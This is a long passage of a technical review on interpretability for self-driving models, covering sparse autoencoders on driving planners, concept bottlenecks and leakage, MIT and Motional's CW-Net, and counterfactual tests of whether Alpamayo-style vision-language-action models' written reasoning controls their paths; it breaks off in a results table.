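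The size of the dictionary matters too. Motzkus and Bernhard trained autoencoders with between 64 and 1,024 features on a driving model called GTRS. Small dictionaries lost detail, while large ones tended to split a single quantity, such as the car's speed, over several features. Features in large dictionaries were also more likely to memorise one stretch of road, because many of the recordings came from the same drives.

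Small reconstruction errors can have large effects. One autoencoder with 128 features reproduced 98.1 per cent of the variance in GTRS's activations, but when Motzkus and Bernhard ran the model on the reconstruction, its driving score fell from 0.524 to 0.418. The missing 1.9 per cent evidently contained something the planner needed, which an assessor would not see by reading the autoencoder's dictionary of features.

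### Naming features and switching them

The dictionary is a numbered list of unlabelled features. To label feature 211, for example, an engineer sorts the pictures by how strongly they activate it and looks at the top few dozen. If they all show cyclists, she writes "cyclist". But the same pictures may also all show pale cycle lanes, or cyclists seen from behind, and she can't tell from this procedure which description is right. She also learns little from the top pictures about the feature's weaker activations, which often have no clear interpretation.

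She can add an attribution map for the feature, but Motzkus and Bernhard warn that these maps can be misleading. A feature may represent lighting or weather, which has no specific location in the image, or the car's own speed, which isn't in the image at all. In GTRS, the maps tended to highlight the centre of the image because of how the network processes images. Motzkus and Bernhard consider it generally infeasible to give every feature a clear meaning.

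To test a feature's label, the engineer changes the feature's strength, leaves the others alone, converts the result back into activations and runs the rest of the model. If feature 211 really represents cyclists and the planner uses it, then raising it on an empty road should make the car slow down or move over, and setting it to zero in a scene with a cyclist should have the opposite effect. She should compare the output with that from the unaltered reconstruction, so that she doesn't also measure the reconstruction error. Raising a feature too far produces activations that never occur in driving, so the model's response may be uninformative. Switching one feature off may do nothing because others carry the same information, and Motzkus and Bernhard found several partly redundant features for a car ahead.

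Testing every feature this way takes many runs, so researchers often begin with an estimate called attribution patching. It multiplies the rate at which an output changes with a feature by the difference between the feature's present strength and its average. If the rate is 0.2, the strength 3 and the average 1, the estimated effect is 0.4. Like the gradient maps, the estimate can be wrong because the rate may change between the two strengths. For the most promising features, researchers then use activation patching, which sets the strength to the average and reruns the model.

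Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, applied activation patching to the connections inside vision transformers, networks that divide a picture into patches and exchange information between them. They paired photographs of an object, such as a zebra, with copies from which an image generator had removed it. They then went through the connections, replacing each one's value with its value from the copy without the zebra, and discarded those whose replacement made little difference. The remaining connections form the circuit, which counts as faithful if the network still recognises zebras when only the circuit carries information from the original picture.

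Żukowska and colleagues report that their circuits were up to ten times sparser than those from earlier methods. In CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, they used circuits to counter attacks in which a misleading word in the picture changes the model's answer. This is good evidence that the circuits take part in the computation. However, a circuit for zebras lists connections that are enough for the model to recognise photographs of zebras, and may not explain what each connection contributes. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes this kind of work on vision transformers as still emerging.

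### Features in a single-camera planner

Two studies from 2026 applied sparse autoencoders to end-to-end driving models. For *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built a planner and trained it on 250,000 samples from Waymo's recordings. It receives one image from the front camera, the car's motion over the past four seconds, and an instruction to go straight, left or right. The motion and instruction set the starting values of a list of 384 numbers, and four processing blocks then add information from the image. From the final list, the planner generates 50 candidate paths, each five seconds long, and picks the one with the lowest predicted error. Its paths were on average 1.40 metres from the human driver's, compared with 1.48 to 1.50 metres for three comparable planners.

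Gagvani and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 384 features, at most 24 of them active at once, on the final list. They grouped features that tended to be active in the same scenes, which gave four clusters of 64, 36, 34 and 27 features. One cluster was most active when the car was moving slowly straight ahead or standing still, another when it was moving fast straight ahead, and the other two in slow left and right turns. Assigning each scene to its most active cluster recovered the route instruction 98.3 per cent of the time, although the autoencoder had not received the instructions as labels.

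This is a weak test because the instruction was one of the planner's inputs, and the planner had copied both it and the car's speed into the list that the autoencoder was trained on. Finding them there shows that the method can recover information already known to be present. The overall accuracy also overstates how well the method works. Accuracy was 99.8 per cent for straight scenes, 92.9 for left turns and 86.4 for right turns, which implies that roughly 80 to 90 per cent of the scenes were straight, so answering "straight" every time would have been correct about that often.

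A more informative experiment asked how much the features depend on the camera. Gagvani and colleagues took 9,000 images and ran each with all three instructions and with two histories, one of a stationary car and one of a car moving steadily at about 6 metres per second. They then divided up the variance of the features by its source:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Route instruction | 26.1% |
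| Past motion | 24.0% |
| Instruction and motion in combination | 16.9% |
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with the other inputs | 18.5% |

The last row covers cases where, for example, an instruction to turn left has a different effect depending on whether the image shows a side road. Two thirds of the variation doesn't involve the image. That may be fine, since going left and going right require very different paths, while a cyclist might require only a small change to one of them. But it means a catalogue of this planner's most prominent features would mostly describe things the engineers had told it.

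The team edited images with an image generator to find features that respond to what the camera sees. They turned 193 green lights red and 95 red lights green, and added 145 pedestrians and 46 stop signs. In one example, when the team turned a light red, a few features changed sharply and the planned path shortened to a stop. Some edits failed. In one, the generator added an oddly placed stop sign, warped the scene and deleted parked cars.

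Then, for the features that responded most to each edit, they compared how much the feature's strength changed when, for instance, the light turned red with how much the planner's braking changed when they increased that feature directly. If a feature passes information about a red light to the braking output, both should go up. The two changes had the same sign 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Their correlation was 0.172, which accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation. Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that some features that respond to the image don't have a clear corresponding effect on braking. This result gives assessors reason not to infer a feature's effect from the images that activate it.

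Their other measurements support this. Raising feature 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes they tested, even though it belongs to the cluster for fast driving on a straight course. They also checked whether raising features that are naturally active on curving paths produces more curvature. The signs agreed for only 40.3 per cent of features, worse than chance. So individual features can work as controls, but the label an engineer would naturally give one may be a poor guide to what it controls.

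The autoencoder did help with one practical task, correcting the planner's scoring. A small add-on that used the autoencoder's features for this reduced the average error of the chosen path by 3.44 per cent. The same add-on reduced it by 2.74 per cent when it used the raw activations instead, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the features.

The team did not test these edits in closed loop. Changing a feature changed the planned path on a recorded scene, but the car never drove that path or met the consequences. They only raised features, so they didn't test whether the planner would fail to brake if it lost its "pedestrian" feature, which is what an assessor would most want to see. They also made no edits involving cyclists. In cyclist scenes, human raters' scores put the planner slightly below both rivals (7.57 against 7.61 and 7.64), although it had the best average overall.

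### Switching off three features

Motzkus and Bernhard worked with existing planners. One of these, GTRS, scores many candidate paths, with separate outputs for aspects of driving such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and making progress. They placed an autoencoder with 256 features immediately before this scoring stage, so that each candidate path had its own set of feature strengths. They then used attribution patching, followed by activation patching, to find which features affected which scores.

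Motzkus and Bernhard followed a group of features that were active when there was a car ahead. The features influenced the collision scores, as one would hope, and more strongly for candidate paths that would hit the car. But the features also influenced the traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard think the model learned this because a car stopped in front often means a red light. An engineer can test this explanation by showing the planner a red light with no car in front.

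In another test, removing the rear camera's image didn't change the features of a planner called iPad at all. The planner had apparently never learned to use that camera. An engineer could have discovered this without an autoencoder by covering the camera and comparing the planned paths, though she would have needed a reason to try.

In the final experiment they looked for features that did harm. Feature 177 had a negative influence on several scores, and features 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it. They set all three to zero in every scene and measured the driving score on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded scenes:

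| Measure | Autoencoder in place | Three features off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

This is a large effect from three features out of 256, and it required no retraining. The improved model also beat the original GTRS, which had no autoencoder and scored 0.524. However, it made less progress because it chose more cautious paths.

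Motzkus and Bernhard selected the three features by their influence on the scores and don't say what they represent. A car that covers less ground has fewer chances to leave the road or hit something, so almost any change that made GTRS more cautious might have raised the score. Switching off three other features that reduce progress by the same amount would have been a useful comparison, but they don't report one. The autoencoder itself also affects the score. A larger one, with 1,024 features, scored 0.552 with nothing switched off, higher than the original model's score. Some of the gain may therefore come from undoing errors that the smaller autoencoder had introduced.

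Motzkus and Bernhard describe the result as improved closed-loop behaviour, but they also call NAVSIM an open-loop benchmark. The experiment still shows that an engineer can find and change internal features that strongly affect driving. An assessor would have to treat the altered planner as a new model and retest it, including in traffic where excessive caution is dangerous.

### Features that depend on the training run

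Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers, and changing them produces a different dictionary of features. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which two runs on the same language model shared only 30 per cent of their features. If a feature that an assessor labelled "cyclist" disappears when somebody repeats the analysis, it is hard to say that the feature belongs to the driving model.

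Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether removing matching features found by different autoencoders has similar effects on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into activations for other programs to use. Li trained five autoencoders on the same layer, paired each sampled feature with its closest counterpart in every other autoencoder, and removed each feature in turn. A pair passed if the difference between the two resulting changes in the network's output was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12 and 70 per cent of pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the size of the autoencoder's dictionary. None passed when Li shuffled the pairs, so the agreement was not due to chance.

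Pairs of features with similar directions sometimes failed the test. In the worst of the three settings, 208 of the 512 pairs that looked like strong matches failed. Only 50 of the 640 features sampled in that setting passed in all four of the other autoencoders, compared with 368 in the best setting. An engineer can at least run this test before relying on a feature, and keep only the features that pass.

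*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions, while each unstable feature has little effect on its own. Groups of unstable features also tend to span the same region of activations in every run, even though each run divides that region differently. These findings are reassuring about a model's average behaviour. They are less reassuring for safety work, where rare cases matter most, because the unstable features were mainly ones that respond to something rare.

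Even a feature that is stable across runs could be wrong, since every run could make the same mistake. Researchers can check correctness only where they know the true features, so in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. The autoencoders recovered 9 per cent of those features. Real activations, whose true features are unknown, may be easier or harder to decompose than the artificial data.

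### What sparse autoencoders are worth

By 2025 some of the method's main developers had lost confidence in it. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reasoned that if autoencoders find the concepts a model really uses, they should help with a practical task. The task they chose was detecting harmful requests to a language model, including requests disguised in ways not found in the training examples.

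An ordinary probe on the raw activations was almost perfect, even on the new disguises. A probe limited to one autoencoder feature couldn't fit its own training examples. With about twenty features, it did well on familiar kinds of request but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed about half the gap. An ordinary probe trained on the reconstructed activations also did worse than one trained on the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost relevant information. The team gave research on improving autoencoders a lower priority, though they didn't call the method useless.

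The team had found one good use for the features, which quickly revealed that the harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant formatting, such as ending in a bracket. They corrected this before comparing the methods. For a cyclist detector, the equivalent would be noticing the pale lanes in the training pictures. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results on such tasks with simpler methods. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe being repeatedly misled by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong method to compare against.

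Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the DeepMind experiment tested the wrong thing. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce a classifier that copes better with new cases, because that depends on whether a few concepts are enough for the task. He also thought that losing to simple probes should lower expectations of interpretability as a whole, not only of autoencoders. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the decision was based on several failed applications as well as known defects in the features, and that useful applications should not be so hard to find if autoencoders were as good as people had hoped.

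Marks sees more promise in using autoencoders when no examples separate a misleading cue from the object to be detected. Suppose an engineer knows that her cyclist detector relies on pale road, but every cyclist in her data is on pale road. She can't train a probe to tell the two apart, but if the autoencoder has a feature that a person can recognise as pale road, she can switch it off. Marks and his colleagues did something similar with a classifier that guessed people's occupations from biographies and relied partly on gender. He concedes that deleting gendered words later worked well on the same task, and another participant doubted that developers would often be unable to collect the missing examples. That doubt seems justified for pale road, because an image editor can put a cyclist on dark asphalt in a few seconds, but it is weaker for a cue that nobody knows how to edit.

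The two sides disagree less than they appear to. One participant described autoencoders as a neat way to make partial sense of activations, closer to clustering algorithms than to a method for discovering a model's true concepts. Marks said he had always treated them that way. Both had given up on, or had never believed in, "enumerative safety", the plan to list everything a model computes and check that nothing on the list is dangerous.

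An assessor of a cyclist detector would need something like that plan to claim that no harmful feature exists. Without it, she can still use these methods in a more limited way. A probe suits hazards she can name, because driving companies already have large collections of labelled cyclists. However, the evidence that probes do better comes from language models. An autoencoder can suggest hazards she hasn't named, and she can test each suggestion by editing images. If it suggests none, she has learned very little. Before clustering, Gagvani and colleagues set aside 125 of their 384 features because each was active in fewer than one scene in 200. That was sensible for their purpose, but if the planner has a feature for a cyclist emerging from behind a van, it is probably among those set aside.

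## Building models whose intermediate steps can be read

Engineers have to guess what a feature found by a sparse autoencoder represents, and the guess may be wrong. They can avoid the guessing by deciding before training what some of the intermediate results will mean. They can split the system into modules, have a single network produce readable outputs as well as a path, or require the model to base its decision on a short list of named concepts.

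### A cyclist in a modular system

Suppose a cyclist is approaching a parked van, 14 metres ahead of a car with a modular system. She may stop behind the van or pull out around it. The (invented) results that the modules pass along might look like this:

| Module | Output | What an engineer can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Cyclist, 14 m ahead, 1 m to the right | The camera picture, or a laser measurement |
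| Tracker | Moving forward at 4 m/s | Her positions in the recording |
| Predictor | 20% chance that she pulls out | What cyclists did in many similar scenes |
| Planner | Slow down | The costs of the other plans |

This planner gives each plan a penalty that depends on what the cyclist does. Keeping the same speed has a penalty of 0 if she stops and 100 if she pulls out, while slowing down has a penalty of 5 either way. With a 20 per cent chance of her pulling out, the expected penalty for keeping the same speed is 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the car slows down. At 3 per cent it would be only 3, and the car would keep its speed.

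If the car keeps going and nearly hits the cyclist, an engineer can check the recorded outputs. She finds the cyclist on the object list, with the right position and speed, and then finds the predictor's 3 per cent. She changes it to 20 and reruns the planner, and the car slows down. She now knows that the predictor was at fault, without needing to know what any of the networks computed internally. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, consider this ability to pinpoint a faulty module the main advantage of modular systems.

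This search can identify the module that failed, but it can't explain the failure. If the cyclist had been missing from the list, the engineer would have known that the detector missed the cyclist, but she would have had to go back to editing images and probing activations to find out why. The same is true of the predictor if it is a network.

The list also leaves things out. A cyclist who looks over her shoulder is probably about to pull out, but a list of only positions and speeds doesn't give the predictor that clue. Engineers can add an entry for head direction, but only if they anticipate the need for it. *PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024) describes the removal of such information bottlenecks as one advantage of end-to-end designs. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn point out that hand-written planning rules can make a car overly cautious and may need revising for each new kind of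 situation.

### Readable outputs beside the path

UniAD, a driving network from 2023, was an influential attempt to train all the stages together while keeping their readable outputs. *GGDriver* (2026) describes it as a chain of detection, tracking, mapping, motion forecasting and occupancy prediction in one network designed around planning. Occupancy prediction estimates which areas of the ground other road users will cover over the next few seconds. UniAD's stages pass learned numbers to each other instead of finished boxes and maps, so a clue like the look over the shoulder can reach the planner even though no readable output includes it. Later networks such as VAD and SparseDrive made this general design more compact and efficient.

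Developers call the extra outputs auxiliary tasks. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives a typical training error for such a network:

L = L_perception + β × L_planning

The first term measures mistakes in the boxes and maps, the second measures mistakes in the path, and β sets how much the path counts. The review argues that auxiliary tasks guide the network's learning and make it easier to interpret. But the formula rewards a correct map and a correct path whether or not the path depends on the map.

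Suppose two of the network's shared activations are a, which is 1 when there are wheels with a rider above them, and b, which is 1 when there is a pale strip of road. The map output draws a cyclist when a is 1, and the planner brakes when b is 1.

| Scene | a | b | Map shows | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist on a pale cycle lane | 1 | 1 | Cyclist | Brakes |
| Empty dark road | 0 | 0 | Nothing | Drives on |
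| Cyclist on dark asphalt | 1 | 0 | Cyclist | Drives on |

If the training data contain only the first two kinds of scene, both errors are zero. In the third kind, the display correctly shows the cyclist, but the car drives at her. An assessor who assumed the display showed the reasons for the car's actions would have expected the car to brake.

PARA-Drive deliberately separates the outputs in this way. Weng and colleagues trained its perception, prediction and planning modules in parallel, with no module depending on another. The modules share only a set of learned features that represent the scene from above. Engineers can therefore switch some modules off while the car is driving, and Weng and colleagues report that their design runs nearly three times as fast without compromising interpretability. However, a map that the planner can do without shows only that the shared features contain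 information about the cyclist, much as a successful probe would. It is not a step in the planner's calculation. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) builds on PARA-Drive partly because its planner does not depend on the auxiliary tasks, and removes those it treats as non-essential.

Good scores on recorded drives don't show that the planner uses the perception stages' output. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) cites a finding that removing the perception input left planners' scores on nuScenes recordings almost unchanged, because the scores depended mainly on the car's own motion. A network could therefore draw accurate boxes around cyclists and plan paths close to a human driver's, even if the boxes had little effect on the paths. In a chain like UniAD's, an engineer can test for an effect by changing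 the numbers that one stage passes to the next and checking whether the path changes. In a parallel design, she has to change the shared features or the image, because changing the map wouldn't affect the path.

Some developers have dropped the readable outputs altogether. GGDriver learns to plan without labelled boxes or maps. It proposes several paths and uses a fixed geometric rule to select the image patches along each one. The network processes those patches again before scoring the path. If a path passes close to a cyclist, an engineer can see which patches the network reprocessed, but not whether it recognised the cyclist.

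### Decisions that must pass through named concepts

A concept bottleneck is meant to guarantee the connection that auxiliary outputs lack. The first part of the network turns the picture into a few values with names, such as "close to cyclist" or "light is red", and the second part makes its decision from those values alone. If the second part is simple, people can read its weights. For example, it might compute

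braking = 0.8 × (close to cyclist) + 0.9 × (light is red)

The 0.8 measures how strongly the car brakes for a nearby cyclist. An engineer can also set "close to cyclist" to zero and calculate what the car would have done.

This only works if the values carry no more information than their names suggest. Suppose there is no concept for which side the cyclist is on, although the car needs to know this to steer around her. Training might lead the first part of the network to output 0.90 for a cyclist on the left and 0.95 for one on the right. A person would read either value as "almost certainly close to a cyclist", but the second part can use the difference:

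steering = 20 × (value − 0.925)

This gives −0.5 for a cyclist on the left and +0.5 for one on the right. If positive numbers mean steering left, the car moves away from the cyclist in both cases. The hidden signal adds very little to the training error. With the error measure used for the toy detector, outputting 0.90 instead of 0.95 raises the concept error from 0.051 to 0.105, and training will favour this change if it reduces the path error by more. Researchers call this hidden signalling "leakage". The explanation "the car steered because it was close to a cyclist" leaves out the information that determined the direction. The network could encode the colour of the road in the same way.

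Engineers can reduce leakage by rounding each value to 0 or 1 before the second part receives it. But ten yes-or-no concepts have only 1,024 combinations, and the model must treat all scenes with the same combination alike. It would respond the same way to a cyclist 3 metres away and one 8 metres away if both counted as close. Adding concepts helps, but each one needs labelled examples. Another approach is to train the first part on the concept labels alone and then freeze it, so that training doesn't push it to encode extra information for the second part. Even then, its exact values may happen to vary with something like the lighting, and the second part can learn to use that variation. Engineers can test for leakage by collecting scenes with the same rounded concepts and checking whether the decision still varies with something that no concept describes.

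Even a bottleneck without leaks doesn't show how the network arrived at a concept. "Close to cyclist" might itself depend on the pale lane.

### CW-Net on a real car

Eoin Kenny and colleagues at MIT and the self-driving car company Motional built the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which adds named concepts to the planner of a working vehicle. They described it in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, published in Nature in September 2026. The original planner converts camera and laser data into an internal summary of the surroundings, and then converts that summary into a path. According to MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the team inserted a concept classifier between these two steps. It translates the summary into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", which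 the last part of the planner must use to choose the path. The team trained the classifier on 130 million driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts, and designed CW-Net to imitate the original planner's decisions so that adding it would not change how the car drives.

The researchers call the explanations causally faithful. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), Motional's account by one of the senior researchers, states that the final stage acts only on the concepts. This is a stronger guarantee than the one in MIT's account, since a stage that merely has to use the concepts might also use other information. It still does not rule out leakage if the stage receives graded values. The explanations also describe the planner with CW-Net installed, so they apply to the original planner only if it reaches the same decisions for the same reasons, which imitation does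 not ensure.

In one test on the vehicle, the car stopped every time it approached a cyclist. The safety driver assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist, but the CW-Net display showed that it was not. The planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and a separate emergency-braking system had stopped the car. MIT AeroAstro attributes this to a model that was not properly configured to detect cyclists. Tomov writes that the vehicle as a whole did detect the cyclist but that the planner did not base its decisions on that detection, which would put this case in the third row of the table above.

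In another test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The display indicated that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle, although there wasn't one. This gave the engineers something to investigate, but it didn't show what in the scene had triggered the false concept. Tomov attributes the error to the planner's training data.

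The vehicle tests had an experienced safety driver at the wheel. MIT AeroAstro says they took place on a private track, while Tomov writes that the team also collected data on public roads around Las Vegas. In larger online studies, people without special expertise then viewed simulations of real driving situations from Las Vegas. MIT AeroAstro reports that the explanations significantly improved participants' ability to predict what the car would do, but gives no figure. A statistically significant gain can be small, so an assessor can't tell from "significantly" alone how much the display would help.

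Better prediction does not necessarily make the car safer. CW-Net imitates the original planner, so the car should make much the same mistakes with it as without it, and any safety benefit has to come from the person watching. Tomov reports that the safety driver became more cautious around the cyclist, and follow-up analyses showed that this was justified. To find out whether such caution prevents collisions, researchers would have to compare collisions or late takeovers with and without the display.

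The display could also do harm. The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that the classifier makes errors, and a false "close to cyclist" might reassure a driver who should intervene. It also relays several limits from the researchers' project page, which describes CW-Net as a proof of concept tested in a limited number of scenarios with one type of planner. Drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display, and a production version would have to avoid distracting them. Motional chose an older, experimental planner with known gaps, so the explanations had more to reveal than they would with a planner that rarely fails.

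The tests are better evidence for CW-Net's value as a tool for developers. From outside, the car appeared to handle the cyclist correctly because the emergency brakes hid the planner's mistake. An engineer could also have found the mistake in a simulator if she had thought to switch off the emergency braking.

### Should high-stakes models be interpretable from the start?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known argument for building readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argued that an explanation produced afterwards cannot match the original model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the user may not know when. Rudin also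 rejected the common belief that a readable model must be less accurate. One of her examples uses three short rules about age, sex and previous offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score whose maker keeps its workings secret.

The first part of her argument applies directly to cars. An attribution map that is right about most cyclists may be wrong about the one in the yellow cape. Her example of the three rules applies less well, because the rules use facts that already have names, such as age and previous offences, and no fully readable program matches deep networks at finding cyclists in camera images. Rudin's answer was to build readable structure into the networks themselves. She worked on ProtoPNet, which classifies a picture by comparing parts of it with typical parts of the training pictures. It might recognise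 a cyclist because one patch resembles a wheel in a training picture. A person can check that comparison, but the network measures resemblance using learned features, so two patches it rates as similar may share only the pale road beneath them.

Rudin's argument is therefore strongest for the later stages of a driving system. Once a detector has produced a list of objects, engineers can write or train a readable program to decide when to brake, and a manufacturer that uses an opaque program should have to show its benefit. Developers can make only parts of the detector's network more readable, and they need to know whether doing so makes the car drive worse.

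### What readability costs

Tomov reports that CW-Net's driving capability differs from that of leading driving algorithms by less than 1 per cent. This is Motional's own figure, and the loss may be larger in rare situations than on average.

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn found that a constraint meant to make a network more interpretable actually improved its driving. They started with TCP, an end-to-end model that drives from a single front camera in the CARLA simulator. TCP's image network produces many grids of activations, which often highlight the same areas, so they added a training term that rewards grids for highlighting different ones. Each grid distributes a total of 1 over its positions, and the term adds up the largest value found at each position. If two grids both put everything on the first of two positions, the largest values are 1 and 0, for a total of 1. If they choose different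 positions, the total is 2. (The full formula also gives weaker grids less weight.)

| Measure | TCP | With the added term |
|---|---|---|
| LAV test routes: driving score | 53.10 | 61.87 |
| LAV test routes: route completed | 88.39% | 98.35% |
| CARLA Leaderboard: driving score | 58.56 | 70.74 |
| CARLA Leaderboard: route completed | 83.14% | 95.60% |

The driving score combines the share of the route completed with a penalty for infractions. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn ran the LAV routes five times. Red-light violations fell from 0.04 to 0.01 per kilometre, but stop-sign violations rose from 0.09 to 0.14, a rise they attribute to faster driving. On the Leaderboard, collisions with vehicles rose from 0.11 to 0.14 per kilometre. The new model came fourth of 31 entries there. The winner, which scored 79.95, had five cameras, a laser scanner and special training on traffic rules.

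The 12-point Leaderboard gain is less certain than it looks, because TCP's score varies widely with implementation details. TCP's developers reported 69, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn's copy scored 58, and another team's copy scored 48. But the added term also raised the score of a second model, TransFuser, from 19.71 to 29.60 on the LAV routes, so the improvement probably isn't an artifact of one TCP implementation.

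The evidence that the model became more interpretable is weaker. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn made maps of the image network's last layer and measured how much of each important object the highlighted area covered. In one simulated town, coverage of cyclists rose from 11 to 55 per cent. But a map that highlighted the whole image would score 100 per cent, and cyclists made up at most about 3 per cent of the highlighted area in any town. The maps also show which patterns dominate the layer, not what the steering depends on. NVIDIA's maps of PilotNet had the same weakness.

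To connect the maps with the driving, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn correlated the amount of highlighting with two steering signals. The correlations were 0.122 and 0.186, which account for about 1.5 and 3.5 per cent of the variation. They claim a threefold improvement for the first signal, but their model accounts for less of the variation than TCP, whose correlation of −0.223 accounts for about 5 per cent.

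These results show that constraining a network's internal activations doesn't necessarily make it drive worse. A strict concept bottleneck could affect driving quite differently, because the grids in this work have no names and the network doesn't have to route its decisions through any stated concept.

### What the companies say about their own systems

Manufacturers mix these designs, and outsiders know how mainly from the companies' own claims. In *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo wrote that the parts of its driving model exchange learned numbers but also produce structured results, such as objects and road elements, which make it possible to check the system's output while the car is driving. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, said in October 2025 that a single network turns camera images into driving commands and can also produce readable outputs,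 such as a three-dimensional map of occupied space. Mobileye describes its system as "compound AI", which combines several networks with explicit components, including formal safety rules. Wayve describes its driving software as end-to-end, with no hand-coded driving rules.

An assessor can't tell from such descriptions whether a path depends on the readable outputs. To show this, the company would have to change an output, or the activations behind it, and report the effect on the path. An object list can be useful even if the planner ignores it, because a separate program can check every planned path against the list and reject one that would hit a cyclist, provided the detector has listed the cyclist.

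## Testing whether a driving model's written reasoning controls what it does

A vision-language-action model (VLA) writes ordinary sentences before it outputs a path, whereas a concept bottleneck uses a few named values. An assessor can treat those sentences as the reasons for the path only if the path depends on them. In 2026, several research teams tested this by changing the sentences and checking whether the path changed, and they reached different conclusions about the same model, NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5.

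### How Alpamayo writes a reason and plans a path

NVIDIA introduced the design in 2025 with Alpamayo-R1 and kept it for Alpamayo-1.5, which it released in March 2026. The model takes in the car's recent motion and images from several cameras. Its language model then writes one sentence, which NVIDIA calls a chain of causation. The sentence gives a driving decision and its cause in the scene, for example "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk."

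A second network, the path decoder, starts with random numbers and refines them in several passes into a path for the next 6.4 seconds. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *VLADriveBench* that the decoder uses activations that the language model stored while processing the images and the sentence. The design therefore gives the decoder access to both but doesn't force it to use the sentence.

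NVIDIA used training to try to connect its model's written reasoning to the path it drives. The model first learns to imitate recorded drives. Then, in reinforcement learning, it tries out sentences and paths, receives a score for each attempt, and shifts towards whatever scores well. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts of this score: the quality of the reasoning, the match between the reasoning and the path, and the quality of the path. NVIDIA added the reward for a match because it had found that rewarding good reasoning alone made the paths worse.

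To check whether the sentence matches the path, a program translates both into the same small vocabulary of actions. If the sentence is "Slow down for the cyclist" and the planned speed falls from 8 to 5 m/s, both translate to "decelerate" and the attempt earns the reward. It would earn the same reward if the decoder had ignored the sentence and slowed because of a parked van.

Developers present such text as a way to inspect a car's decisions, and there is some reason to accept this for Alpamayo. The model produces the sentence before the path, the decoder has access to the sentence, and training rewards a match between the two. Because each sentence names a decision and a cause, an engineer could search a month of driving for every stop whose stated cause was a cyclist. NVIDIA has also reported its own measurements of how well the text and path match, although Nguyen and colleagues note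 that it did not publish the method.

Other VLAs connect text and path differently. AutoVLA generates its reasoning as text, then continues the same sequence with special symbols that each represent a short piece of movement. ORION generates written answers to three questions about the scene, the important objects and the right driving decision. Its language model then condenses the images and answers into one internal summary, and another network uses that summary to generate the path.

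### Changing the text while the images stay the same

Gabriel Manalu and colleagues at the South Korean university KAIST tested all these models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. Their procedure is easiest to follow with an example, for which the distances here are invented:

1. Run the model on a recorded scene and keep its text and path. The text is "Slow down for the cyclist."
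2. Replace the text with "Keep your speed, the road is clear." Let the model plan again with the same images, past motion and random numbers. The path moves by 0.9 metres on average.
3. Do the same with a harmless paraphrase, "Reduce speed because of the cyclist." The path moves by 0.3 metres.
4. Subtract the second distance from the first. The change of meaning accounts for 0.6 metres.
5. Blank the cameras and measure how far the path moves. If it moves by 3 metres, the change of meaning had 20 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras.

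The paraphrase is necessary because any new wording slightly changes the activations and therefore the path. Blanking the cameras provides a scale for judging path changes in each model, since some models' paths move more easily than others. The team also fed each model its own unedited text in the same way, to check the procedure.

They edited the text in five ways: deleting it, replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length, inserting a decision from another scene, having a language model change the decision to a different one, and negating the decision with a fixed template. They used 799 scenes from DriveLM, which adds written annotations to nuScenes recordings, and 349 driving events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV collection. The table gives each edit's effect, minus the effect of the paraphrase, as a percentage of the effect of blanking the cameras.

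| Model and recordings | Deleted | Filler | Other scene's decision | Rewritten decision | Negated decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0 | 16.6 | 0.5 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
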